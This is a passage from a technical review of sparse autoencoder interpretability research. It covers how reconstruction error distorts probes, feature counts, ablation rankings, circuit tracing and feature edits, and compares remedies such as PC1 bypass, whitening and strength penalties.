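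The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on two sets. One came from the same sources as the training prompts. The other used different datasets, jailbreaks absent from training, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A probe on the full activation scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The next table shows how much lower a probe on the reconstruction scored.

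| SAE | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, trained further on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The missing variance hardly affected the probes on familiar prompts, so a test on those alone would have made the reconstruction look almost lossless. With the original SAE, the loss in probe performance was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts. There, the SAE's probe ranked about 5% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on the full activation.

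Smith and colleagues also trained probes on individual features. A probe on the best single feature did not fit even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 features did, and they also worked on new prompts from the same sources, but on the unfamiliar set they did clearly worse than probes on the full activation. Further training on chats closed about half of this gap but recovered only about a fifth of the loss from the reconstruction. The extra training seems to have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer features rather than by restoring missing information.

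These experiments did not include a probe on the error term alone. Such a probe could show that a concept is readable from the error, but not that the reconstruction lacks it, since both can contain the concept. Comparing the full activation with the reconstruction is more useful because it shows what a user of features loses.

### A wider test, and a feature that knew only English

Harmful intent is only one concept, and it may be unusually hard for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on up to 128 selected SAE features with five standard methods that used the full activation. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, ranging from which sport an athlete plays to whether a sentence is grammatical.

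Their main test imitates a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on new data. With SAE probes among the choices, the practitioner picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also gave no average advantage with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The main results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, although the SAE did better on a few datasets there.

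One apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank when they were compared with a better baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, instead of its strength at the last token, while the standard methods still saw only the last token. The SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When the researchers added a standard probe that could also draw on every token, that share fell to 8.7%.

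A feature can fail on unfamiliar text. In a separate experiment, one Gemma Scope feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

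To test whether the SAE probes were relying on accidental patterns in the training data, the team also asked a language model to rank each probe's features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the original drop. The features themselves generalised poorly, so choosing them more carefully could not fix most of the problem.

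### What these failures say about missing variance

A weak feature probe doesn't by itself show that an SAE has lost information. Replying to the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, sparse probing tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few human concepts, which may not be true for a given task. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own results.

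This objection applies to probes on a few features, but less to the reconstruction probe, which could use every direction in x̂ and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. But that loss is modest, and much of the disappointment with SAE probes came from comparing selected features with the full activation. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the large gap was still evidence against SAEs, because either the model did not use harmful intent as a concept or the SAE had failed to learn it.

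SAEs did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In the DeepMind study, a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed such clues before training the final probes. This correction also helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison understates how useful the features were.

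Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences in a standard dataset, including many that the dataset labelled as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than a classifier trained on the full activation. The team also found the faulty labels by examining the classifier's most confident mistakes.

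*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for this exploratory use. Missing variance does less harm here, because one informative feature can be enough to reveal a problem. But finding no feature that points to a flaw in a dataset does not rule one out, because evidence of it may lie in the error term. Google DeepMind reduced its basic research on SAEs after the probing results, though it released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training included a method meant to reduce absorption, which causes features to miss some occurrences of their concept.

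### Firing counts and prevalence

Missed occurrences matter most when researchers count. A prevalence estimate is the share of texts that contain a concept, and the simplest way to get one from an SAE is to count the texts on which the concept's feature fires. Let π be the true share, s the proportion of true cases on which the feature fires, and q the proportion of other texts on which it fires by mistake. Then

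measured share = s × π + q × (1 − π)

Suppose s is 60% and q is 0.5%. If 10% of texts contain the concept, the feature fires on 6.45% of all texts, so the estimate is about a third too low. If only 0.1% of texts contain it, the feature fires on 0.56%, which is more than five times the true rate. As a concept gets rarer, false firings come to outnumber missed ones, and the estimate goes from too low to too high.

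If s and q are known, the equation can be solved for π, but both rates have to be measured on the same kind of text as the text being studied. For the "living room" feature, s would be high in English and close to zero in French, so using the feature to compare English and French novels would make living rooms seem almost absent from the French ones.

Thresholds can turn a moderate loss of measured strength into a large counting error. In the two-model example, one SAE captured 80% of a concept and the other 60%. Suppose the concept has a true strength of 3 whenever it appears, and a researcher counts every text with a measured strength above 2. The measured strengths are 2.4 and 1.8, so the researcher counts every case in model A and none in model B. If the true strengths were instead spread evenly between 0 and 10, the researcher would count 75% of cases in model A and 67% in model B. The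 size of the bias depends on how many cases lie near the threshold, which average reconstruction error doesn't measure.

Under the TopK sparsity rule, features compete for a fixed number of places, so the same amount of a concept may register in a simple sentence but not in a complicated one. In a prevalence study, the concept would then seem rarer in complicated text. TopK also makes the number of active features nearly useless as a measure of how complicated a text is.

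A feature can also fail to fire on its concept when the reconstruction is perfect. In absorption, a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs where both apply. Suppose a dictionary has features for European cities and for Paris, and the Paris direction already includes the "European city" component. The SAE can then reconstruct an activation about Paris without the broader feature. As *Resurrecting the Salmon* notes, this lowers the broader feature's recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. A direct reading along w would still be correct, because nothing is missing from x̂, but a count based on the broader feature would leave out Paris.

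More active features usually mean a lower reconstruction error, but not more accurate counts. David Chanin tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs of five types, with L0 values from 15 to 45, and scored how closely their learned directions matched the true ones and whether their features fired at the right times. The firing score falls with both missed and false firings. At high L0, the directions still matched well, but for most types of SAE the firing score had passed its peak and was falling.

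An ordinary probe doesn't reveal excess firing, because it can learn to ignore weak firing. A count includes weak firing unless the researcher sets a suitable threshold. Discarding strengths altogether can also lose information. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes became less accurate when they replaced each feature's strength with 1 if it exceeded 1, and with 0 otherwise.

Missing features can also distort counts of shared features, such as those the Qwen Team uses to find redundant tests of model ability. If two tests differ mainly in concepts that the dictionary lacks, the count will overstate their similarity.

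### Whether lower error predicts better scores

*SAEBench* (2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types with eight kinds of measurement. It reports that gains on indirect measures of quality, such as reconstruction, did not reliably lead to better practical performance, which suggests that missing variance is not the main obstacle. Matryoshka SAEs were the clearest example. They reconstructed activations slightly less well than other types but were much better at keeping different concepts in separate features.

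Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes on Gemma-2-9B improved with higher L0 but barely changed with width. Increasing either one normally reduces reconstruction error, so lower error can't fully explain why higher L0 helped. For GPT-2, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the relation between width and probe accuracy as complex and different for each dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probe accuracy was slightly higher for newer types, but the trend was not statistically significant.

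Korznikov and colleagues used a baseline of random feature directions to show that large differences in reconstruction error can have small effects on a probe. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening the activations made sparse probes more accurate but reconstructions less accurate. Part of this conflict may come from the choice of error measure, since whitening raised total FVU in Qwen-2.5-7B but lowered content FVU.

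The benchmarks are also noisy, which would hide a real relationship if one existed. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the variation to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each can distinguish them.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
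| Probes on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probes on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 113 datasets come from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and they make the result much steadier than that of the original SAEBench probing test, which uses five. The last two tests delete features. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting the features for a misleading cue makes a biased classifier fairer. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the features for one class harms that class's classifier more than the classifiers for other classes.

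Both deletion tests also failed more basic checks. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. For the artificial activations, Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features and their exact strengths, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. He recommends using neither test.

Probe accuracy was a better indicator of SAE quality. For concepts that the SAEs had enough capacity to learn, its rank correlation with the quality of the learned directions was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of features. But it no longer distinguished good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE detected a single true feature with more than 99% accuracy, although the match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

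Chanin then compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. When the SAEs were very different, the scores broadly agreed on how to rank them, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average correlation was 0.08. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished these similar SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

Differences in reconstruction error are therefore the easiest differences between SAEs to detect, but a repeatable score does not necessarily measure what the researcher cares about. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many of the settings tested, SAEs had similar reconstruction scores on trained Pythia models and on versions with random weights.

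## How missing variance biases ablations, circuits and edits

Probes and counts only read features, but researchers also delete a feature and measure how much worse the model performs, trace how features in one layer produce features in later layers, or edit a feature to change the output. The error term can bias all three of these methods because it may carry some of the same information as the features.

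### Deleting a feature with and without the error

Researchers can delete a feature from the original activation, which keeps the error term, or from the reconstruction, which drops it. If q is the feature's strength times its direction, g the slope of the loss and H its curvature, the damage is approximately

from the original: −g·q + ½ qᵀHq

from the reconstruction: −g·q + ½ qᵀHq + qᵀHε

The extra term can be large when the feature and the error carry the same concept. Suppose a concept has a reading of 5, with 3 from the feature and 2 from the error, and the model acts on the concept whenever the reading is above 1. Subtracting the feature from the original activation leaves a reading of 2, so the model's behaviour doesn't change and the feature looks unimportant. Subtracting it from the reconstruction lowers the reading from 3 to 0, and the model stops acting on the concept.

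In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) often multiply a feature's strength by −1 instead of setting it to zero, and they discuss this choice in connection with unexplained variance. In the example, this would lower the reading to −1 and stop the behaviour even if the error were kept.

Deleting an SAE feature can have no effect on a model's output even when adding the feature's direction changes it. In a toy model with known features, Bal found five pairs of concepts stored in opposite directions. Some of the matching SAE features never fired when their concept was present, so deleting them had exactly zero effect. Steering along their directions still changed the output for that concept specifically.

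### Features that cancel each other

Deletion can mislead even when the reconstruction is almost perfect. Delisle and Tan trace one such failure to PC1, the direction that massive activations dominate. Suppose an activation extends 10 units along PC1. A single feature pointing along PC1 could rebuild this with a strength of 10. Two features could also do it if each is 80° from PC1 and they lean to opposite sides:

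d₁ = cos 80° v + sin 80° u

d₂ = cos 80° v − sin 80° u

Here v is the unit vector along PC1 and u is a unit vector perpendicular to it. If both features have strength 28.8, their components along v add up to 10, and their components along u, about 28.4 each, cancel.

| Features deleted | Squared error along PC1 | Squared error outside PC1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 25 | 804 | 829 |
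| Both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Deleting one feature causes eight times as much squared error as deleting both. Most of that error lies outside PC1, where the deleted feature no longer cancels the remaining one. Keeping the error term doesn't help, because subtracting the feature from the original activation removes the same vector.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by splitting each feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, and deleting each part separately. These are the results for the 50 most damaging features in Qwen-2.5-7B:

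| Part deleted | One feature at a time, increases in loss added up | All 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Part outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

Almost all the damage from deleting features one at a time came from outside PC1, but most of the damage from deleting all 50 together came from losing PC1 itself, as the two-feature example predicts.

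They also measured cancellation directly in the features that lean towards PC1. For the parts of these features' contributions outside PC1, they divided the sum of the squared lengths by the squared length of the sum. The ratio was 457 in Qwen and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 for random sets of features.

### Importance rankings that change with the seed

Researchers often rank features by deletion damage and study the top of the list. If the ranking identified the features a model depends on most, those features should reappear when the SAE is retrained from another seed. Delisle and Tan found the opposite in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models. They summarise the sharing rate of the 50 most damaging features in these five models as 5–11%, against 47–63% for the whole dictionary. Their model-by-model results have a slightly wider range:

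| Model | Whole dictionary | 50 most damaging | 50 most damaging, PC1-aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

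The last column leaves out every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes only 0.7–3.9% of the features in each model, but that includes most of the top features in the unstable rankings. In GPT-2, the exclusion reduces the average damage from deleting a top-50 feature from 0.097 to 0.013 nats. In Gemma-2-9B, the damage falls only from 0.018 to 0.015 nats.

The problem is weaker in Llama, where PC1-aligned features fire almost only on the start token and so account for less of the average damage. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a second ranking, covering 1,500 features and three seeds, gave a top-50 sharing rate of 56% instead of 39.5%.

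The Gemma models have the lowest PC1 shares, and their most damaging features are unusually stable, but that stability depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan multiplied each feature's strength by the slope of the loss, top-50 sharing was 46% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, below the rate for the whole dictionary in both models. Circuit tracing often relies on such slopes, so a Gemma circuit could still contain features that change from seed to seed.

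The choice of tokens and replacement value also affects top-50 sharing. With the same GPT-2 dictionaries, leaving the first token out of the loss raised sharing from 5.5% to 70%. In another test, Delisle and Tan left inactive features unchanged and replaced each active feature's strength with a positive value that the feature takes elsewhere, instead of with zero. Top-50 sharing was then 83% in GPT-2 and 28% in Pythia-1.4B.

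The instability is worst at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 features recurred, compared with 60% of the top 300 and 47% of the whole dictionary. A study that averages over hundreds of features is therefore much less vulnerable to this instability than one that interprets the top ten.

### Editing a feature to change the output

Delisle and Tan also tested whether editing the highest-ranked features could change a model's choice of verb. Each test started with a sentence such as "The key near the cabinets", where the model should prefer "is" to "are". A donor sentence changed the subject to "keys", and a control sentence changed only the other noun. They chose five features from the top 50 and set them to their strengths in the donor sentence. An edit succeeded if the model switched verbs with the donor strengths but kept the original verb with the control strengths.

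They ran one version of the test on the original activation and another on the reconstruction:

error kept: x′ = x + Σ (new strength − old strength) × direction

error dropped: x̂′ = x̂ + Σ (new strength − old strength) × direction

| Model | Error kept, top 50 | Error kept, PC1-aligned excluded | Error dropped, top 50 | Error dropped, PC1-aligned excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
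| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 77.1% | 77.1% |

In Pythia-1.4B, excluding PC1-aligned features raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% without changing the SAE. The dictionary already contained a useful agreement feature, but cancelling features had pushed it out of the top 50. Editing a single feature accounted for almost all of the gain, with a success rate of 31.8%. Gemma-2-2B did not have this problem, and its success rate stayed near 65%.

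In all four models, edits succeeded more often without the error term, possibly because it still carries the original subject's grammatical number. Suppose a plural subject gives a reading of 5, with 2 from the features and 3 from the error, and a singular subject gives −5, with −2 and −3. If an edit changes the features from plural to singular but keeps the error, the reading is −2 + 3 = 1, which is still plural. Without the error, the reading is −2, so the edit works.

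Doubling the change to the features would also work in this example, because 5 − 2 × 4 = −3. When Delisle and Tan doubled their edits and kept the error term, success after the exclusion rose from 9% to 49% in GPT-2 and from 32% to 73% in Pythia-1.4B. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a larger edit could also compensate for relevant features they hadn't edited. The two versions of the test also used different sentences and rules for choosing features, so the error term may not account for the whole gap between them.

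Excluding PC1-aligned features doesn't always make edits more successful. With the error dropped, the success rate stayed at 0% in Pythia-6.9B and went from 32% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something, the best result in any model was 12%. That task may depend on information from several layers or on features outside the top 50, as well as on the error term.

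### Error nodes in feature circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia-70M through SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of each layer. Because these SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance, the researchers made each error term a node in the circuit alongside the features.

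They scored nodes with pairs of sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in m when it takes its value from the other sentence while the rest of the input stays the same. Testing every node separately would be slow, so they estimated the effects from slopes:

effect of a feature ≈ (g·d) × change in its strength

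effect of an error node ≈ g·(change in ε)

Here g is the slope of m with respect to the activation, averaged over ten points between the two values. Unlike a feature, an error node is a whole vector, which can carry many concepts at once and has no interpretation of its own.

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

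where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. If m is 4 in the full model, 3 with the circuit alone and 0 with everything averaged, faithfulness is 75%. They measure completeness by calculating the same score for everything outside the circuit. A value near 0 means that the rest of the model can't perform the task by itself.

A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison favours the feature circuit, because one error node contains hundreds of numbers and a neuron only one. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely reduced the circuit's performance, while removing only the error nodes for attention and feed-forward outputs reduced it less. *RelP* (2025), which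 estimates effects by a different method, found the same pattern. The residual stream carries the outputs of all earlier layers, so its error nodes can probably hold more of the information a task needs.

Deleting only a few of the feature nodes in these circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. The circuits therefore need the features as well as the information in the errors.

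Circuits built from neurons need no error nodes, because the neurons together reproduce the model exactly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares several kinds of neuron with SAE features on the same agreement tasks. It challenges the assumption that circuits are small only when built from SAE features, although individual neurons are often harder to interpret.

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to edit a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They examined the 67 features in its circuit and deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

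| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The test set contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the last column. The edit brought the score close to that level without deleting any error terms. The errors may still have contained information about gender, but the edited classifier hardly used it.

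### How much influence passes through errors

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace the computation behind one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build them from transcoder features instead of SAE features, so each error node represents the part of a feed-forward layer's output at one token that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Error nodes influence later features but have no inputs, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

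The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts when its reconstruction errors were left out. To build an attribution graph, the researchers add the errors back and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, however large the errors are, so an exact match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

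To measure the errors' influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix of connections, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They calculate two scores from these matrices. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths made only of features. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that influence the output most. A high completeness score is good, unlike in Marks and colleagues' measure of the same name.

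For example, suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score uses a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 1.8 = 0.67.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example prompt:

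| Transcoder with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement | Influence from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The 39% and 63% cited earlier for dark matter are these two results, so they describe a single prompt, not an average.

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets a fifth of its input from errors, a two-step path retains 64% of its influence and a four-step path retains 41%. A cross-layer feature can write to many later layers, which shortens the paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

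Reconstruction error can understate how much of a circuit is missing. The cross-layer transcoder has an average normalised error of about 11.5%, but on the example prompt, errors account for 39% of the influence. The two percentages measure different things, and the influence figure uses absolute values, so errors with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling.

Simplifying a graph to make it readable increases the unexplained share further if deleted nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

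Researchers can build similar graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open tool that works with pre-trained transcoders and includes error nodes. Anthropic's scores can't be applied to Gemma, Llama or Qwen, because a score depends on the transcoder and the prompt as well as the model. A fair comparison between these families would need the same prompts, transcoders trained the same way, and equal amounts of pruning.

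In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, linear maps from the SAE outputs of earlier components predicted at most about 10% of the error of SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Earlier features would therefore give little help in tracing an error node at that layer further back. A linear map from the full activation predicts much more of the error for many SAEs, perhaps because the activation still contains information that the earlier SAEs also missed.

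### What an incomplete circuit can establish

A circuit with a large error share can still show that particular features affect an output if researchers test those features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that handled the last digits and another that estimated the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, while the features for approximate size stayed mostly unchanged. The experiment supports two partly separate paths even though the transcoder's normalised error for this model was 21.7%.

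Such tests become less reliable across more layers. An attribution graph keeps each error node fixed, although changing an early feature in the real model can also change later errors. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in a version with fixed errors, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, though part of it may arise because the version with fixed errors also fixes normalisation.

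An incomplete circuit is much weaker evidence that a model does not use a concept. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal but couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. Even if the graph had contained no feature for harmful code, the model might still have detected it.

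Reconstruction errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose features for a concept carry 60% of the influence on an answer in one model and 30% in another, while errors carry 10% and 40%. If some of the errors' influence also comes from that concept, its true share could be anywhere from 60% to 70% in the first model and from 30% to 70% in the second. The two models could therefore rely on the concept equally, even though its share in the feature circuits alone is twice as large in the first model.

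## Ways to reduce the error or account for it

Researchers can shrink the error term by changing the dictionary's size, the activations it is trained on, the encoder, the training text or the training loss. None of these changes eliminates the error, so a feature-based study also needs to measure how much the error affects its result.

### Wider dictionaries and more active features

The simplest remedy is to use a wider dictionary or allow more active features per token (a higher L0). In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, doubling the width lowered content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131, and raising L0 from 64 to 128 instead lowered it to 0.113. If every further doubling cut the error by the same proportion, halving the original error would take a dictionary about 40 times as wide, or about 370 active features per token. GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions, so a sum of 370 features is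 hardly sparse. The 40-fold estimate is too low, because the error levels off as dictionaries grow.

A wider dictionary takes more compute and leaves a larger share of its features inactive. About 93% of the features in the standard GPT-2 dictionary still fired after training, compared with 79% in one twice as wide. Allowing more features to be active on each token (a higher L0) makes each token's explanation longer. In Bal's toy model, SAEs with a higher L0 had lower error but recovered fewer of the known features.

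### PC1 bypass

Several earlier comparisons handled PC1 separately from the dictionary. Delisle and Tan call this method PC1 bypass. They estimate PC1's direction v from 50,000 training activations and measure how far each activation x extends along it from the average x̄:

c = v·(x − x̄)

They then remove this component, train the SAE on what is left, and put the component back before the later layers receive the reconstruction:

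SAE input = x − x̄ − cv

x̂ = x̄ + cv + SAE output

The later layers still get the PC1 value they depend on, but the SAE no longer spends features on rebuilding it.

| Model | Fall in content FVU | Fall in splice cost | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 43.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
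| Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.4% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9% | 0.6% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 2.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Outside Qwen, bypass barely changes the error, and its main benefit is making the features with the largest ablation effects reproducible. In Qwen, bypass also increased the share of the dictionary in use, raising the number of features that fire on more than about 0.1% of tokens from 5,098 to 7,638.

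Removing one direction seems to be enough. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 principal components gave 74% to 90%. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, sharing was already 96% and bypass did not improve it. PC1's share of the variance is therefore worth checking before retraining.

The method requires a new SAE with different features and adds one number per token, c, that no feature explains. Its effect on readability is also mixed. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe the 100 most damaging features, then tested how well another could use the descriptions to predict where those features fire. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions, the average AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. Features that fire only on Llama's start token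 may simply be easy to describe.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* suggests extending PC1 bypass from one dense direction to a small set of them, which would carry information past the sparse features. Each added direction would probably lower the error, but the features would then describe less of the activation.

### Whitening

Whitening keeps PC1 in the SAE's input but makes it much smaller. If λᵢ is the variance along principal component vᵢ, Delisle and Tan rescale the activation's component along it to

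zᵢ = vᵢ·(x − x̄) ÷ √(λᵢ + ε₀), where ε₀ = 0.0001 × λ₁

One method trains the SAE on rescaled activations and undoes the scaling afterwards. A constant, ε₀, stops the method from magnifying directions that have almost no variance.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the variance outside PC1 totals only about 11 times ε₀, so most of the other directions individually have variance far below ε₀ and get nearly the same scaling. Whitening therefore mainly shrinks PC1 relative to the other directions, by a factor of up to 100, which probably explains why it works about as well as bypass. With 64 coefficients in total, whitening lowered content FVU by 39.4%, and bypass lowered it by 37.6%.

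Whitening improved Qwen's predictions from the reconstruction, even though total FVU was 2.4 times as high as with the standard SAE. Judging by total and content FVU, about three-quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1, compared with almost none of the standard SAE's, so losing precision along PC1 did little harm in Qwen. A study that uses whitening should report splice cost, because total and content FVU can move in opposite directions. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening hardly changed content FVU.

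### A penalty on feature strength

TopK training is indifferent between one feature along PC1 and two that lean away from it and cancel. In the earlier example, a single aligned feature needed a strength of 10, while two features at 80° to PC1 needed 28.8 each, or 57.6 in total. Adding a small penalty on total strength makes the second solution more expensive:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Delisle and Tan found that setting the penalty to β = 0.3 in GPT-2 raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9% and left content FVU and L0 almost unchanged. The penalty makes different training runs reconstruct PC1 from more similar features. It does not remove PC1 from the rankings, since 73% of the top 50 features still pointed partly along PC1.

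The penalty has to be tuned for each set-up. In Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 gave 94% sharing with almost no change in error, but β = 10 cut L0 to about 8 and raised content FVU from 0.23 to 0.54. In a second GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, β = 0.3 made the SAE collapse. Almost no features fired, and content FVU was 1.00, no better than always predicting the average.

Delisle and Tan also tried starting one feature along PC1 instead of adding a penalty. This raised GPT-2's top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%, but content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

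An L1 penalty has to be much stronger when it is the only source of sparsity, which causes shrinkage and can leave features permanently inactive. Chaudhry and colleagues reduce both problems by giving each feature its own penalty, low if the feature is usually active and high if it is not. They also add a small penalty on squared strengths. On artificial data whose true directions overlapped heavily, TopK left more than 95% of its dictionary unused at typical sparsity levels, while their method left about 41% unused. However, they trained every SAE without the extra loss that TopK SAEs normally use to revive inactive features, so the comparison probably makes TopK look worse than it is in practice. On Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, they describe their method's reconstruction only as competitive with the alternatives, which is a weaker result.

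### Leaving extreme tokens out of training

Filtering removes the activations that make PC1 dominant before training starts. Delisle and Tan dropped training activations that lay more than ten times the median distance from the average, then tested the SAEs both on ordinary tokens and on all tokens:

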